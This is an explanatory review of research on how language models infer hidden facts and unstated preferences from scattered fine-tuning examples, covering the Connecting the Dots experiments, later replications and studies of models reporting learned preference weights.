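# How language models infer hidden facts and unstated objectives from scattered fine-tuning examples

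## What does it mean to infer a hidden variable from fine-tuning examples?

Inductive out-of-context reasoning is a large language model's ability to infer something that no single training example states from many separate examples, and to use it later to answer different kinds of questions. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues introduced the idea and its standard illustration in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They trained a model on distances and compass directions between known cities and a place labeled "City 50337", then asked it which foods people commonly eat there. The place was Paris, and only the distances and directions linked the label to it.

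They studied this because a developer might delete a dangerous fact, such as how to synthesize a pathogen, from a model's training text and still leave indirect evidence of it scattered through other documents. If a model can piece that evidence together, deletion offers less protection than it seems to. Similarly, a set of examples can consistently serve a goal that nobody wrote down, and a model trained on them may learn the goal along with the answers.

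### Training on examples and reading them in a prompt

A language model takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, a very large collection of adjustable numbers. Pretraining, the first round of training, sets these weights using a huge body of text. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, typically prompts paired with the answers the trainer wants.

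Standard fine-tuning, as Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) describe it in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, minimises a simple quantity, the negative log-probability of each token in the given answer:

loss = −Σ log p(token in the example | all the text before it)

The training algorithm repeatedly takes a few examples and moves every weight slightly in the direction that lowers this loss. At the model's output, each candidate token has a score that determines its probability. If the model gave the demonstrated token a probability of 0.6, the update raises that token's score in proportion to the remaining 0.4 and lowers every other token's score in proportion to its own probability. Thousands of these updates make the given answers more probable. They can also change the model's other answers, because the same weights produce every answer. *Learning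 Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies how learning one example changes a model's predictions on others.

A user can also put the examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning and does not change the model's weights. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compare fine-tuning to a closed-book exam and in-context learning to an open-book one. A model has access to all the examples in its prompt while it answers, but after fine-tuning it has only what the updates left in its weights.

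Models often do better with examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning on the same examples. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave a model one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities with the name first, then asked it to pick the name that fitted a description. The model was nearly perfect with the whole dataset in the prompt, but scored close to zero after plain fine-tuning on the same data. Treutlein and colleagues found the opposite on their tasks. GPT-3.5 did worse with up to 200 examples in the prompt than after fine-tuning, and going from 10 examples to 200 helped little or not at all. However, they chose the tasks to show what fine-tuning can do, did not try to optimize the prompts, and did not suggest that the result holds in general. Ghosh and colleagues taught artificial grammars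 to 18 open models and found that fine-tuning did better on new strings from the same grammar, while the two methods did equally well on strings from different grammars. So neither method is better in general. But the celebrity result shows that fine-tuning can fail to teach a model to reverse even a fact that the training data states outright, which makes its success with unstated facts more surprising.

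### The formal frame

A latent variable is a quantity that shapes the training examples but never appears in them. Treutlein and colleagues write it as z, one member of a set Z of possibilities. The experimenter fixes z, draws training documents d₁, d₂, …, dₙ from a process φ_T(z), fine-tunes the model on them, and then asks it test questions Q drawn from a second process, φ_E(z). The questions must differ in form from the documents and require knowledge or skills from pretraining, and the test prompt must contain none of the documents. In the city example, z is Paris, the documents give distances and directions, and the questions are about countries and food.

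Passing the test requires information about z because the documents and the correct answers are related only through z. For example, the distance from City 50337 to Sydney is relevant to a question about the local cooking only because it helps identify the city. Any improvement that the documents bring to the answers must therefore come from information about z. That information can be partial: a model that had narrowed the place down to somewhere in France would name the country correctly but might still get the city wrong. The argument also doesn't require the model to store z as a separate item that an observer could find and read.

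A model can still be right by guessing. One that often answers "Paris" will sometimes be right about City 50337 whatever its training. For most questions, the experimenters control for this by measuring how often the model gives the same target answer to prompts about other variables. In their task on arithmetic functions, for instance, they compare how often a model gives the definition x + 14 when the prompt names the function x + 14 with how often it gives that definition when the prompt names a different function. With 19 functions, a model that always gave some definition from the list, but hadn't learned which name went with which, would be right one time in 19. Only performance above such a baseline counts as evidence that the model has learned z.

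Inferring a hidden variable from fine-tuning examples is a type of out-of-context reasoning. In out-of-context reasoning, a model reaches a conclusion from premises it saw in training that appear neither in the prompt nor in any reasoning it writes out. In the inductive form, the conclusion depends on many examples together.

### How weak evidence adds up

Coin flips make it easy to calculate how evidence adds up across documents. In one task from Treutlein and colleagues, each training document gives the result of a single flip of a coin with a neutral name such as KLS. One test question asks whether 100 flips of KLS more likely gave 70 heads or 80.

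Suppose the coin's true probability of heads is 0.8, the only rival hypothesis is 0.7, and the two start at even odds. Each flip multiplies the odds by the ratio of the probabilities that the two hypotheses assign to it. A head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.8 by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14. A tail multiplies them by 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67. Natural logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, in units called nats: a head adds 0.1335 and a tail subtracts 0.4055. Since 80% of flips are heads, the average gain per flip is

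0.8 × ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.3) = 0.1068 − 0.0811 ≈ 0.0257 nats.

Odds of 9 to 1 correspond to ln 9 ≈ 2.197 nats of evidence, which takes about 85 flips at 0.0257 nats per flip. As a check, 68 heads and 17 tails in 85 flips give odds of 8.9 to 1.

That is an average, and chance matters a lot in a sample this small. With 65 heads instead of 68, the odds fall below 2 to 1. Treutlein and colleagues use a stricter standard, the number of flips at which the best possible decision rule picks the wrong hypothesis less than 10% of the time. They get 122 flips, or 200 for an error rate below 5%. Their training set contained 1,500 flips of each coin, far more than either standard requires. If a model still cannot tell 0.7 from 0.8, the problem is in what it learned or how it answers.

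Gradient updates can do a version of this sum without explicitly using probability theory. If a model currently gives heads a probability of 0.75, then by the rule above, each head raises the score for heads by 0.25 units and each tail lowers it by 0.75. A hundred flips of the 0.8 coin give 80 × 0.25 − 20 × 0.75 = +5. A hundred flips of the 0.7 coin give 70 × 0.25 − 30 × 0.75 = −5. (This assumes the steps are so small that the model's probability stays close to 0.75.) The increases and decreases cancel only when the model's probability matches the coin's actual frequency of heads, so the weights come to depend on a number that no example contains.

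This explains how a model can predict flips at the right rate, but not how it can answer the question about 70 or 80 heads, because training never rewarded answering such questions.

### When the hidden variable is an objective

The latent variable need not be a fact about a city or a coin. An implicit objective is a goal, preference or disposition that the training examples consistently serve but never name. In the terms of the formal frame, it is a latent variable that ranks options: z determines which of two options comes out ahead, and each example records only the winner. Two choices by someone looking for a flat are enough to show the dependence:

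- Between a large flat on a noisy street and a small flat on a quiet street, the buyer takes the small, quiet one.
- Between a large flat on a quiet street and a small flat on a noisy street, the buyer takes the large, quiet one.

Neither line gives a reason. The choice of the small, quiet flat alone would fit a buyer who cares only about having less to clean, but the choice of the large one rules that buyer out. Suppose large scores +1 and small −1, quiet scores +1 and noisy −1, and the buyer adds up the scores with weights s for size and q for quiet. Choosing the small flat requires q > s, and choosing the large one requires q > −s. Together they require q > |s|, so quiet outweighs size whichever size the buyer prefers. It would take more choices to learn which size that is.

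Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) use the same scheme in *Self-Interpretability*. They randomly draw five attribute weights for each imaginary decision-maker and never show any of the weights in training.

Under this definition, a hidden city and a hidden preference are both hidden variables, and some of the literature groups them together. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) counts both a model's inference of a latent value and its ability to describe the behaviour it was trained to display as inductive out-of-context reasoning. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) lists "inductive function learning" beside "inductive persona learning", and its example of the latter is a model that trains on risky financial choices and then describes itself as risk-loving. The shared definition does not show that the same process inside the model produces both. A model that reliably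 outputs the quiet flat already behaves, at least on those prompts, as if it preferred quiet, whereas a model does not take on a goal by predicting distances from Paris.

### Predicting, using and stating

"The model learned z" can mean three things, which experiments measure separately. The model may predict new examples of the kind it was trained on, such as another coin flip, distance, or choice between flats. It may use z on new kinds of tasks, such as deciding whether to bet 25 or 75 on the coin KLS landing heads. Or it may state z in words or numbers when asked, without having been trained to do so. This is verbalisation, and Treutlein and colleagues call the questions that test for it "reflection" evaluations.

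A model that succeeds at one test may fail at another. In a task that required learning an unnamed mixture of two functions, GPT-3.5 reproduced the training distribution almost perfectly but did poorly, though better than the baseline, at picking out the two functions. In the coin task, GPT-4 did very well on the bets and similar questions but scored low when asked for the bias itself. Models trained on x + 5 often defined the function as x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, which suggests they had learned that it adds a small number but could not produce the right one.

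A model's failure to state z is therefore weak evidence that it has not inferred z. A correct statement is stronger evidence that it has, provided the model could not have worked out the answer from its own earlier behaviour in the same context. Plunkett and colleagues guard against this by never letting a model make choices and report the weights behind them in the same context window. They estimate those weights from the choices alone, then compare the estimates with the model's report.

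### Where the term came from

The phrase "out-of-context" began as a play on "in-context". A 2023 workshop abstract, *Out-of-context Meta-learning in Large Language Models*, used it for a model's tendency to absorb content more readily from text that looks broadly useful, such as text from an authoritative source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used the term "out-of-context learning" in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* because their models had to combine definitions in some training documents with questions and answers in others.

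Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) borrowed the term in *Taken out of context* and gave the first definition of out-of-context *reasoning*. By their definition, it occurs when a training document influences a model's output even though the document's relation to the prompt is not obvious and takes real understanding to see. They trained models on statements such as "Pangolin answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin", and the models then had to reply in German to a prompt that mentioned only Latent AI. The training data states every premise, as it does in the schema from Evans's slides, *Out-of-context Reasoning in LLMs*, where one training document contains "A implies B", another contains "A", and the prompt asks only whether B is true. Treutlein and colleagues kept the rule against written reasoning but removed the stated premises, so the model had to induce the fact from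 its consequences.

In March 2026, Evans gave a looser definition that covers any conclusion requiring non-trivial reasoning that does not appear in the context window. Examples include doing mental arithmetic on numbers in the prompt and naming, without intermediate steps, the writer who won the Nobel Prize in the year Taylor Swift was born. The inductive experiments fit this definition as well as the older ones.

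It is still unclear when the reasoning happens. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and Clive-Griffin, 2025) describes the model as combining the scattered observations "at inference", that is, while it answers. Evans allows that in some inductive cases part of the reasoning happens during training, as the model finds a compact way to fit the data. Treutlein and colleagues also favour training. Their models mostly failed when the examples were in the prompt, so it seems unlikely that the same models could recall memorised examples and work out the answer while responding. This inference is reasonable but indirect, because it is based on how GPT-3.5 performed with a prompt, not on an examination of the fine-tuned model's internals.

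## Can a model recover a hidden city, function or rule?

*Connecting the Dots*, which Treutlein and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in December 2024, tested whether models can recover hidden information using five tasks, each with a different kind of hidden variable. Most of the experiments used GPT-3.5, which newer models have overtaken. The results show that a model of that generation already had the ability, but they are a poor guide to how well a current model would do.

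The experimenters fine-tuned GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. For every task, they varied the wording of the training prompts so that the model would not overfit to one template. They repeated each task with new data, training 10 models on Locations, Functions and Parity Learning, 20 on Mixture of Functions and 24 on Coins.

| Task | Hidden variable | A training example | Number of examples | A test question |
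|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Which real cities five code numbers stand for | The distance between Santiago and City 50337 is 11,800 kilometers | 25,225 | What country is City 50337 in? |
| Functions | What 19 functions with random names compute | `kwoats(-75)` prints −19 | 96,000 | What function does `kwoats` compute? |
| Coins | How often each of four coins lands heads | `KLS.flip()` prints H | 6,000 | Is KLS more or less likely to land heads? |
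| Mixture of Functions | Which two of five functions produce the answers | 76 gives 75, 45 gives 44, −19 gives −20 | 6,000 | Which of these five functions could have produced the answers? |
| Parity Learning | Whether each of eight variables is 0 or 1 | `(RDLLW + UHYCS + WQQKG + ZAQMU) % 2` prints 1 | 32,000 | What is the value of `WQQKG`? |

### Ruling out lucky answers

Comparing a fine-tuned model with the same model before fine-tuning is too easy a test here. GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning has never seen the label "City 50337", so it usually refuses to say which city the label refers to and scores close to zero. A model that had learned only to answer such questions with the name of some famous city would easily score higher.

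For most questions, Treutlein and colleagues therefore used the stricter baseline described earlier, which is how often the fine-tuned model gives the same answer when the question contains a different label.

Models refuse multiple-choice questions less often, so the untrained model was a useful comparison on Locations. It showed whether the right option stood out for reasons unrelated to the training data. Early on, when the options were France and the countries nearest to it, even an untrained model tended to pick the country in the middle of the others, which was France. The experimenters then switched to countries around Belgium: France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom.

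### Five disguised cities

The code numbers in Locations stood for Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. For each hidden city, the experimenters chose 500 known cities and asked about the distance and the compass direction, in five wordings each, which made 5,000 examples. Another 45 examples compared the hidden city with the other hidden cities and with itself, bringing the total to 5,045 per city and 25,225 in all.

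All 500 known cities were at least 2,000 km from the hidden one. Otherwise, a single example placing City 50337 a few kilometres from Versailles would have revealed its identity. The experimenters also added a random error of up to 200 km to each distance and rounded the result to the nearest 100 km, so that the model could not match it to a figure memorised in pretraining.

According to an instruction at the top of every prompt, a GPS company had given cities around the world code numbers, and the assistant had access to their real names. The model therefore only had to infer which city each number stood for.

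GPT-3.5's estimates of the distance from the hidden city to a new city were typically off by 283 km when the new city was at least 2,000 km away. It did worse on nearer cities, probably because its training examples included no such short distances. When asked to name the hidden city, it was right 56% of the time. The researchers also asked which of five foods people commonly eat there, with the four wrong options taken from nearby countries. To answer, the model has to connect the label to the country and then the country to its food. GPT-3.5 gave the right food a probability of 57% on average, compared with 20% for blind guessing.

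These figures apply only to very famous cities. When the hidden city was Ankara, GPT-3.5 answered Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. It could tell Paris from London, but it had trouble telling Paris from a small city in France. The two hypotheses in the previous section's coin calculation started at even odds, but here Istanbul started out so much more probable than Ankara that the distances could not make Ankara the likelier answer. Treutlein and colleagues chose large, well-known cities to avoid this problem, so we can infer little from the 56% about how well GPT-3.5 would identify an obscure town.

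### Nineteen functions

No single example in the Functions task identifies a function. For instance, dividing by 4 and rounding down turns −75 into −19, and so does adding 56, so the model needs other examples to tell them apart. The division is the only one of the task's 19 functions that fits this example, but the model had no list of candidates.

GPT-3.5 could have done well on its training task without learning the rule. The inputs ran from −99 to 98, and each of these 198 numbers appeared about 13 times per function, which may be often enough for the model to memorise the outputs as a table. The questions about definitions and inverses matter because a table of outputs does not contain a definition.

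The experimenters graded each definition by running the model's Python code and checking its outputs. GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions. It was right about 65% of the time on x − 1, but it struggled with 3x + 2 and −5x + 3, which combine multiplication and addition, and showed no sign of success on x + 5. Treutlein and colleagues could not explain why the results for x − 1 and x + 5 differed so much when the functions are so similar. They suggest that the other functions in the training set, the way the model splits text into tokens, or noise may be responsible. Some of the random names, such as ones starting with "py", also led the model to print a Python object's memory address instead of a definition.

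To test whether GPT-3.5 had merely recognised functions that are common in its pretraining data, such as x − 1, the experimenters trained models on a second set of functions, which added or subtracted constants as large as 883. The models could define and invert even x + 883, which is rare in programs. This makes recognition a less likely explanation, and the failure on x + 5 more puzzling.

The models were weakest at combining hidden functions. Treutlein and colleagues included practice questions in the training data only for this test, because it was too hard without them. They trained the model to combine eight of the functions, for example by feeding the output of one into another, and then tested it on functions it had only seen individually. The model beat the baseline by 6% when feeding one function's output into another, and by 20% when adding or subtracting two outputs.

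### Running a function backwards

GPT-3.5 could also invert functions. In one question, the model had to give a possible input for a function called `qwyxbb` that had returned −76. The function subtracts 1, so the answer is −75.

This is notable because training had always given the input first and the output second, and language models are bad at reversing what they learn in fine-tuning. A model that has learned "A is B" often cannot name A when given a description of B. Researchers call this the reversal curse, and Evans lists it as a fundamental limitation of out-of-context reasoning. The fine-tuned model in the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues showed the same problem when it could not match descriptions to fictional celebrities.

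GPT-3.5 could invert the functions it learned, though the reversal curse should have prevented this if the model had stored each function as 198 separate pairs. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it succeeded because the link between an input and an output follows a simple rule, unlike the arbitrary link between a name and a description, and because pretraining had already taught the model how to invert simple functions. If they are right, the model goes from the label `qwyxbb` to "subtract 1", in the usual direction, and then solves an ordinary arithmetic problem, so it never has to reverse anything it learned in fine-tuning.

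The models could also pick which of five names belonged to a given function. This is weaker evidence against the reversal curse than it looks, because all five names were in the prompt. A model could go from each name to its function, as in training, and choose the one that matched.

### Coins with a hidden bias

In each run of the Coins task, two coins were fair, one favoured heads, and one favoured tails to the same degree. The bias was 0.7 in the training data for half of the 24 GPT-3.5 models and 0.8 for the other half.

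The models learned which way a coin was biased, beating the baseline both when asked whether it was more or less likely to land heads and when deciding how much to bet on it. But they could not tell biased coins from fair ones.

When asked to choose between 0.7 and 0.8, every model preferred 0.8, including those trained on 0.7. However, the models trained on 0.8 preferred it more strongly, and the experimenters could correctly sort 22 of the 24 models into the two groups from the strength of this preference alone. The models had therefore retained some information about the size of the bias, but you could not find it by reading a single model's preferred answer.

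The models also learned biases that were too strong. Under the update rule described earlier, a model trained on a coin that lands heads 80% of the time should predict heads with a probability of 0.8. The models instead gave heads a probability of about 0.97 for that coin, and about 0.82 for one that lands heads 70% of the time. Treutlein and colleagues do not know why. They mention that OpenAI had already trained these models on human feedback, which is known to make outputs less varied, and that the fine-tuning service might include steps OpenAI has not disclosed.

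The models' stated biases might therefore have matched the probabilities they had learned, even if those probabilities were wrong. To test this, the experimenters rescored the stated biases against the learned probabilities. GPT-3.5's score fell and GPT-4's rose, so the test did not settle the question.

### A rule with no name

A label such as "City 50337" may help a model by giving it something to attach its conclusions to, and it also hints that there is something to find. The Mixture of Functions task has no such label. In each training document, the model must map three inputs in a row to outputs using the same function. The next document may use a different function, and nothing in the text indicates that there are two functions.

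The first output in each document is the most informative, because the model cannot yet know which of the two functions applies. The best it can do is divide its probability between the two possible answers, and GPT-3.5 learned to do this almost perfectly. The experimenters then listed all five functions and asked the model which ones could have produced the answers. A response counted as correct only if it named both functions and no others. A model that knew there were two functions, but not which two, would be right one time in ten.

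As noted earlier, GPT-3.5 did poorly on this question but still beat the baseline. It also had some success at saying how many functions there were and at giving the largest or smallest output that a particular input could produce, so a label is not essential for recovering hidden information.

Even here, the experimenters gave the model some help by inserting a prompt in the style of the training data, with the answers blanked out, before each question about which functions were in use. They did this because it improved the results. The familiar format may have partly served as a label.

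### Eight hidden switches

In Parity Learning, each of eight variables has a hidden value of 0 or 1. Each training document gives the parity of the sum of four to six variables, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Suppose that A + B + C + D is odd and A + B + C + E is even. Then D and E must differ, but the two sums don't determine which of them is 1. The model has to combine at least eight independent sums to determine all eight values.

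Parity is a well-known hard problem for learning algorithms because a model that has learned all but one of the variables in a sum can still predict the answer no better than chance.

The version that GPT-3.5 had to solve was somewhat easier. The experimenters allowed a variable to appear more than once in a sum, and two copies of a variable always add up to an even number. In A + A + B + B + C, only C affects whether the sum is odd or even, so the document effectively gives C's value. If sums of four, five and six terms were equally common, about 6% of the documents, or some 1,900, simplify to a single variable like this. These documents may have given the model a starting point for working out the rest.

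After training, GPT-3.5 gave a variable's true value an average probability of 80%, compared with 50% for guessing, whether the question was in Python or in English. It could also use the values, for example to predict which of two words, such as "Song" or "Fox", a short program would print when the choice depended on a hidden variable. Because the models had been trained only on zeros and ones, they tended to answer 0 or 1 to any question, so for this test and several others the experimenters first showed them a few solved examples with unrelated variables.

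Treutlein and colleagues repeated this task with Llama 3, an open model from Meta. The 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions both beat the baseline, but they were trained on 384,000 examples, 12 times as many as were used for GPT-3.5.

### The same examples in the prompt

GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks when the examples were in its prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. The experimenters put 10, 100 or 200 relevant training documents before each test question and did not let the model write out any reasoning. With this setup, GPT-3.5 essentially failed to beat the baseline on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning. It beat the baseline on the two function tasks, but on average it did worse than the fine-tuned models. It did better than them on some individual questions, such as those that involved feeding one hidden function into another.

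The comparison is uneven, because the fine-tuned models had seen thousands of relevant examples and the prompt held at most 200. This matters for the coin question about 0.7 and 0.8, where even an ideal reasoner needs the 122 flips mentioned earlier. But a shortage of evidence cannot explain the result on Parity Learning. Two hundred sums are more than enough to determine eight variables, and a patient person could find them by hand. GPT-3.5 could not even predict the next sum, because it was limited in how much it could compute internally before answering.

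This result rules out the idea that the test questions are easy to answer by matching them to similar-looking examples, since having the examples in the prompt should then have been enough. The result is also the basis of the earlier argument that the inference takes place during training.

Treutlein and colleagues did not optimise the prompts, and they left testing written reasoning for future work. They tried GPT-4o on some of the Locations questions, and with the documents in the prompt it did better than GPT-3.5 had, but not as well as a fine-tuned model. A current model that could reason in writing about the same 200 documents would probably do most of these tasks easily.

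### Replications and extensions

Treutlein and colleagues warned that their results varied a great deal between runs and depended on how they phrased the prompts. They wrote four of the five tasks partly as Python code because early trials had gone better that way, and they tried many ways of asking for a coin's bias before choosing one that seemed to work slightly better. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to draw dangerous conclusions from scattered training examples, since that would take much more complex reasoning.

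Later work suggests that the training method matters as much as the prompt. In 2025, Wang and colleagues repeated Locations and Functions on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They trained LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights, and left the original weights unchanged. A language model processes text in a series of layers. Gemma learned almost nothing it could use on the test questions when every layer had an adapter, but it often succeeded when only one layer did. On the function 3x + 2, accuracy was high across a range of early and middle layers and highest at layer 2. On Tokyo, the model did noticeably better than nothing only when the adapter was in layer 14, 15 or 16.

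This is probably because the larger set of adapters fitted the training examples too closely. The same model gave opposite results on the same task depending on which weights the training could change, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that a model cannot infer a hidden variable. Gemma's success on 3x + 2 does not mean that it outperformed GPT-3.5, which had struggled with that function. Wang and colleagues checked only whether Gemma's most likely next token was correct, whereas GPT-3.5 had to write out a whole definition.

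In all of these Locations experiments, the model already knew the hidden city by another name. Park (2026) studied entirely new places in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*. He trained small models from scratch on seven kinds of geometric question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them or the angle that three of them form. The models saw the cities only as code numbers, without coordinates. Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, fine-tuned a model on 100,000 examples of one kind of question that included them, and tested whether it could answer the other kinds of question about the new cities.

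How well the model could use the new cities depended on the kind of question it was trained on. After training on angles, it could use them in every other task to a significant extent, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances. Adding distance questions to another kind of training data gave worse results than using that other kind alone. When Park tried to read the new cities' coordinates from the model's internal activations, the errors were nearly ten times as large if the training had included distances. A model trained on the Atlantic cities from the start placed them as accurately as any others, so their location was not the problem.

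This seems to conflict with GPT-3.5's success in learning about City 50337 partly from distances. There are at least two ways to reconcile the results. GPT-3.5 only had to connect a label to a city it had already learned about, while Park's models had to find a place for a new one. The training data for Locations also always included compass directions, so the experiment does not show that distances alone would have been enough. Park's models were also tiny and had not been trained on ordinary text, so it is risky to apply his result to large language models.

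A follow-up in the same artificial world offers one explanation for why results vary so much. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. They then trained each model on a new task, giving the angle between two lines, each joining two cities. In each training example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all outside them. The test mixed the two groups.

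The 278 models ended pretraining with almost the same loss, within 5% of each other, but their accuracy on the mixed questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Of these models, 216 did no better than one that had failed to generalise. Most of them had still learned the training task well, with a median accuracy of 0.89 on new questions that stayed within one group. Repeating the fine-tuning with the data in a different order changed the results much less, except for models near the borderline.

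The models differed in how pretraining had arranged the cities inside them. In a separate version of the experiment, Yang and Park supplied the true coordinates directly, and accuracy on the mixed questions rose from 0.17 to 0.90. Scrambled coordinates made no difference.

The parallel with *Connecting the Dots* is loose, because these models were learning to answer a new question about familiar cities rather than identifying a hidden one. But it points to variation between pretraining runs, which the GPT-3.5 experiments could not have detected. The 10 to 24 models fine-tuned on each task had different data, but they all started from the same pretrained model. A model from a different pretraining run of GPT-3.5 might have learned x + 5 and failed on x − 1.

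## Can a model recover an unstated objective from choices?

Choices are less direct evidence than distances or function outputs. A distance from Sydney narrows down where City 50337 can be, but a choice shows only which of two options was picked, and the options usually differ in several ways. Even so, Plunkett and colleagues found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024, could learn detailed preferences from choices and then state them in numbers with moderate accuracy. Other researchers have trained models to take every gamble, or to lead a conversation partner into saying a particular word, and then asked the models about their own tendencies and aims.

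### A hundred shoppers with random tastes

Plunkett and colleagues made up 100 shoppers, each with a familiar name and one kind of purchase. Macbeth always chose between condos, Thor between refrigerators, and Jason Bourne between central vacuum systems. Each shopper's two options always differed on the same five attributes, which for the vacuum systems were suction power, noise, dirt capacity, hose reach and filtration efficiency.

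Each character's five attribute weights were drawn uniformly at random from −100 to +100. A positive weight means the character wants more of the attribute, and a negative weight means less. Macbeth was therefore as likely to prefer small condos with low ceilings as large condos with high ones, so a model could not use common sense about condos to guess his tastes.

The training data contained 50 choices by each character, or 5,000 in total. Each example contained an instruction to imagine being the character, a description of two options, and the letter of the one the character chose. Both models trained for three passes over the same examples.

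### How weights turn into a choice

Each character chooses the option with the higher score, where

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄ + w₅x₅.

Here w₁ to w₅ are the character's weights and x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes, rescaled so that square feet and decibels are comparable. On a scale from 0 for the lowest possible value to 1 for the highest, a 1,400-square-foot condo scores 0.6 for size when sizes run from 500 to 2,000 square feet.

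Suppose Macbeth has the weights in this invented example:

| Attribute | Weight | Condo A | Condo B | Points for A | Points for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | +60 | 0.6 | 0.3 | +36 | +18 |
| Ceiling height | −80 | 0.8 | 0.2 | −64 | −16 |
| Natural light | +20 | 0.7 | 0.5 | +14 | +10 |
| Walkability | −30 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −12 | −27 |
| Quiet | +50 | 0.6 | 0.5 | +30 | +25 |
| Total | | | | +4 | +10 |

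Macbeth chooses condo B only because of its low ceilings. A suits him better on the other four attributes, including walkability, which he dislikes. But the training example would contain just the two descriptions and the letter B. A reader would see someone pass up a bigger, brighter and quieter home for one in a more walkable neighbourhood, and would probably conclude that he likes to walk to the shops.

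*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes the same problem in data about real people. A student who chooses Brown University over Penn State probably wants small classes, but a preference for names early in the alphabet would explain the choice equally well. We dismiss the second explanation because we know what students tend to care about. With random weights, this background knowledge doesn't help, and a model can tell the explanations apart only by combining many choices.

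### What a choice can and cannot reveal

A choice between two options gives at most one bit of information, and it gives a full bit only if both options seemed equally likely beforehand. Fifty choices therefore give at most 50 bits about a character's five weights. In practice they give fewer, because once a learner knows roughly what Macbeth likes, it can predict most of his choices and learns much only from choices between options he likes about equally.

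In the example, choosing B tells the learner that A's score minus B's score is negative:

0.3 × size + 0.6 × ceiling + 0.2 × light − 0.5 × walkability + 0.1 × quiet < 0,

where each word stands for Macbeth's weight on that attribute. Any five weights that satisfy this inequality fit the choice. The next choice adds another inequality with different coefficients, and the set of weights that fit all of them shrinks.

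A learner can infer only the ratios between the weights from error-free choices, however many it sees. Multiplying all five weights by the same positive number changes the size of the gap between two scores but never its sign, so Macbeth would make the same choices with weights of +6, −8, +2, −3 and +5. The learner could find out that low ceilings matter to Macbeth four times as much as natural light, but not whether he cares strongly about either.

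The rate of errors in a character's choices would reveal the missing scale of the weights. In the standard model of noisy choice, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also use, the probability of choosing B is 1/(1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is B's score minus A's. If we divide Macbeth's weights by 100, the gap is 0.06 and he picks B 51.5% of the time. If we make those smaller weights ten times as large, the gap is 0.6 and he picks B about 65% of the time. Larger weights therefore make his choices more consistent. But Plunkett and colleagues' characters never made mistakes, so their choices don't provide this evidence of scale.

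With weights drawn as they were here, a learner that knew every ratio but assumed each character's largest weight was 100 would still give answers with a correlation of about .99 with the true weights, where 1 is a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear relationship. The missing scale therefore can't explain why a model does much worse.

### What GPT-4o learned and what it could report

After training, the experimenters gave each model 50 new choices per character, with each choice in a separate context. They used logistic regression to find the five weights that best predicted the model's choices from the differences between the options. These are the weights the model was using, whether or not they matched the ones the experimenters had drawn.

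To get the model's own report of its weights, the researchers showed it another pair of options and asked it to rate, from −100 to 100, how heavily it was weighting each of the five attributes, without giving its decision. They did this ten times per character and averaged the answers.

The table gives the correlations from all three of their experiments.

| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
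| Weights in use and the characters' true weights | .84 | .87 |
| Reported weights and weights in use | .54 | .50 |
| Weights reported by the original model and weights in use after training | .10 | −.01 |
| Reported weights and weights in use, after practice at reporting | .74 | .75 |
| The same for new characters, before practice | .46 | .40 |
| The same for new characters, after practice | .71 | .70 |

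Both models learned to choose much as the characters would, and their reports were clearly related to their choices. Plunkett and colleagues compared the reports with the weights the models used in choosing, because a model that learns a wrong weight and reports it is describing its choices accurately.

Guessing could still have helped the models in this comparison. They had not learned the random weights perfectly, so they may have kept some of their original, sensible preferences, which they could have guessed. To check, the experimenters put the same questions to the original models, which had never seen the characters' choices. These models' answers had almost no relationship to the trained models' weights, so common sense explains very little of the .54 and .50.

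It is harder to tell how precise the reports were. Suppose the weights are spread evenly between −100 and +100, and a model answers +50 for every positive weight and −50 for every negative one. Its answers would have a correlation of .87 with the true weights. If it got the sign right only 81% of the time, the correlation would be .54, the same as GPT-4o's. This correlation is therefore good evidence that GPT-4o could report the direction of its preferences, but it does not by itself show that the model could report their strength. However, 50 choices give only a rough estimate of five weights, and the resulting measurement error makes the reports look less accurate than they are.

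### Practice at reporting

In a second round of fine-tuning, Plunkett and colleagues gave the models examples of correct reports for 50 characters. They tested the models on the other 50, then swapped the two groups and averaged the results. The correlations rose to about .75. For comparison, the highest correlation found between the weights people report and the weights they use is about .80.

The practice examples contained nothing about the test characters, whose weights were random, so the extra accuracy must have come from information the models already had but had not expressed. The first set of reports understated what the models had learned from the choices, as GPT-4's answers about the bias of its coins had.

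The experimenters used the characters' true weights as the correct answers in these examples, even though the models were using slightly different ones. They suspected that the differences came from ordinary leftover preferences, such as one for larger condos. If the experimenters had used the models' actual weights as the correct answers, the models might have improved simply by learning to report those preferences.

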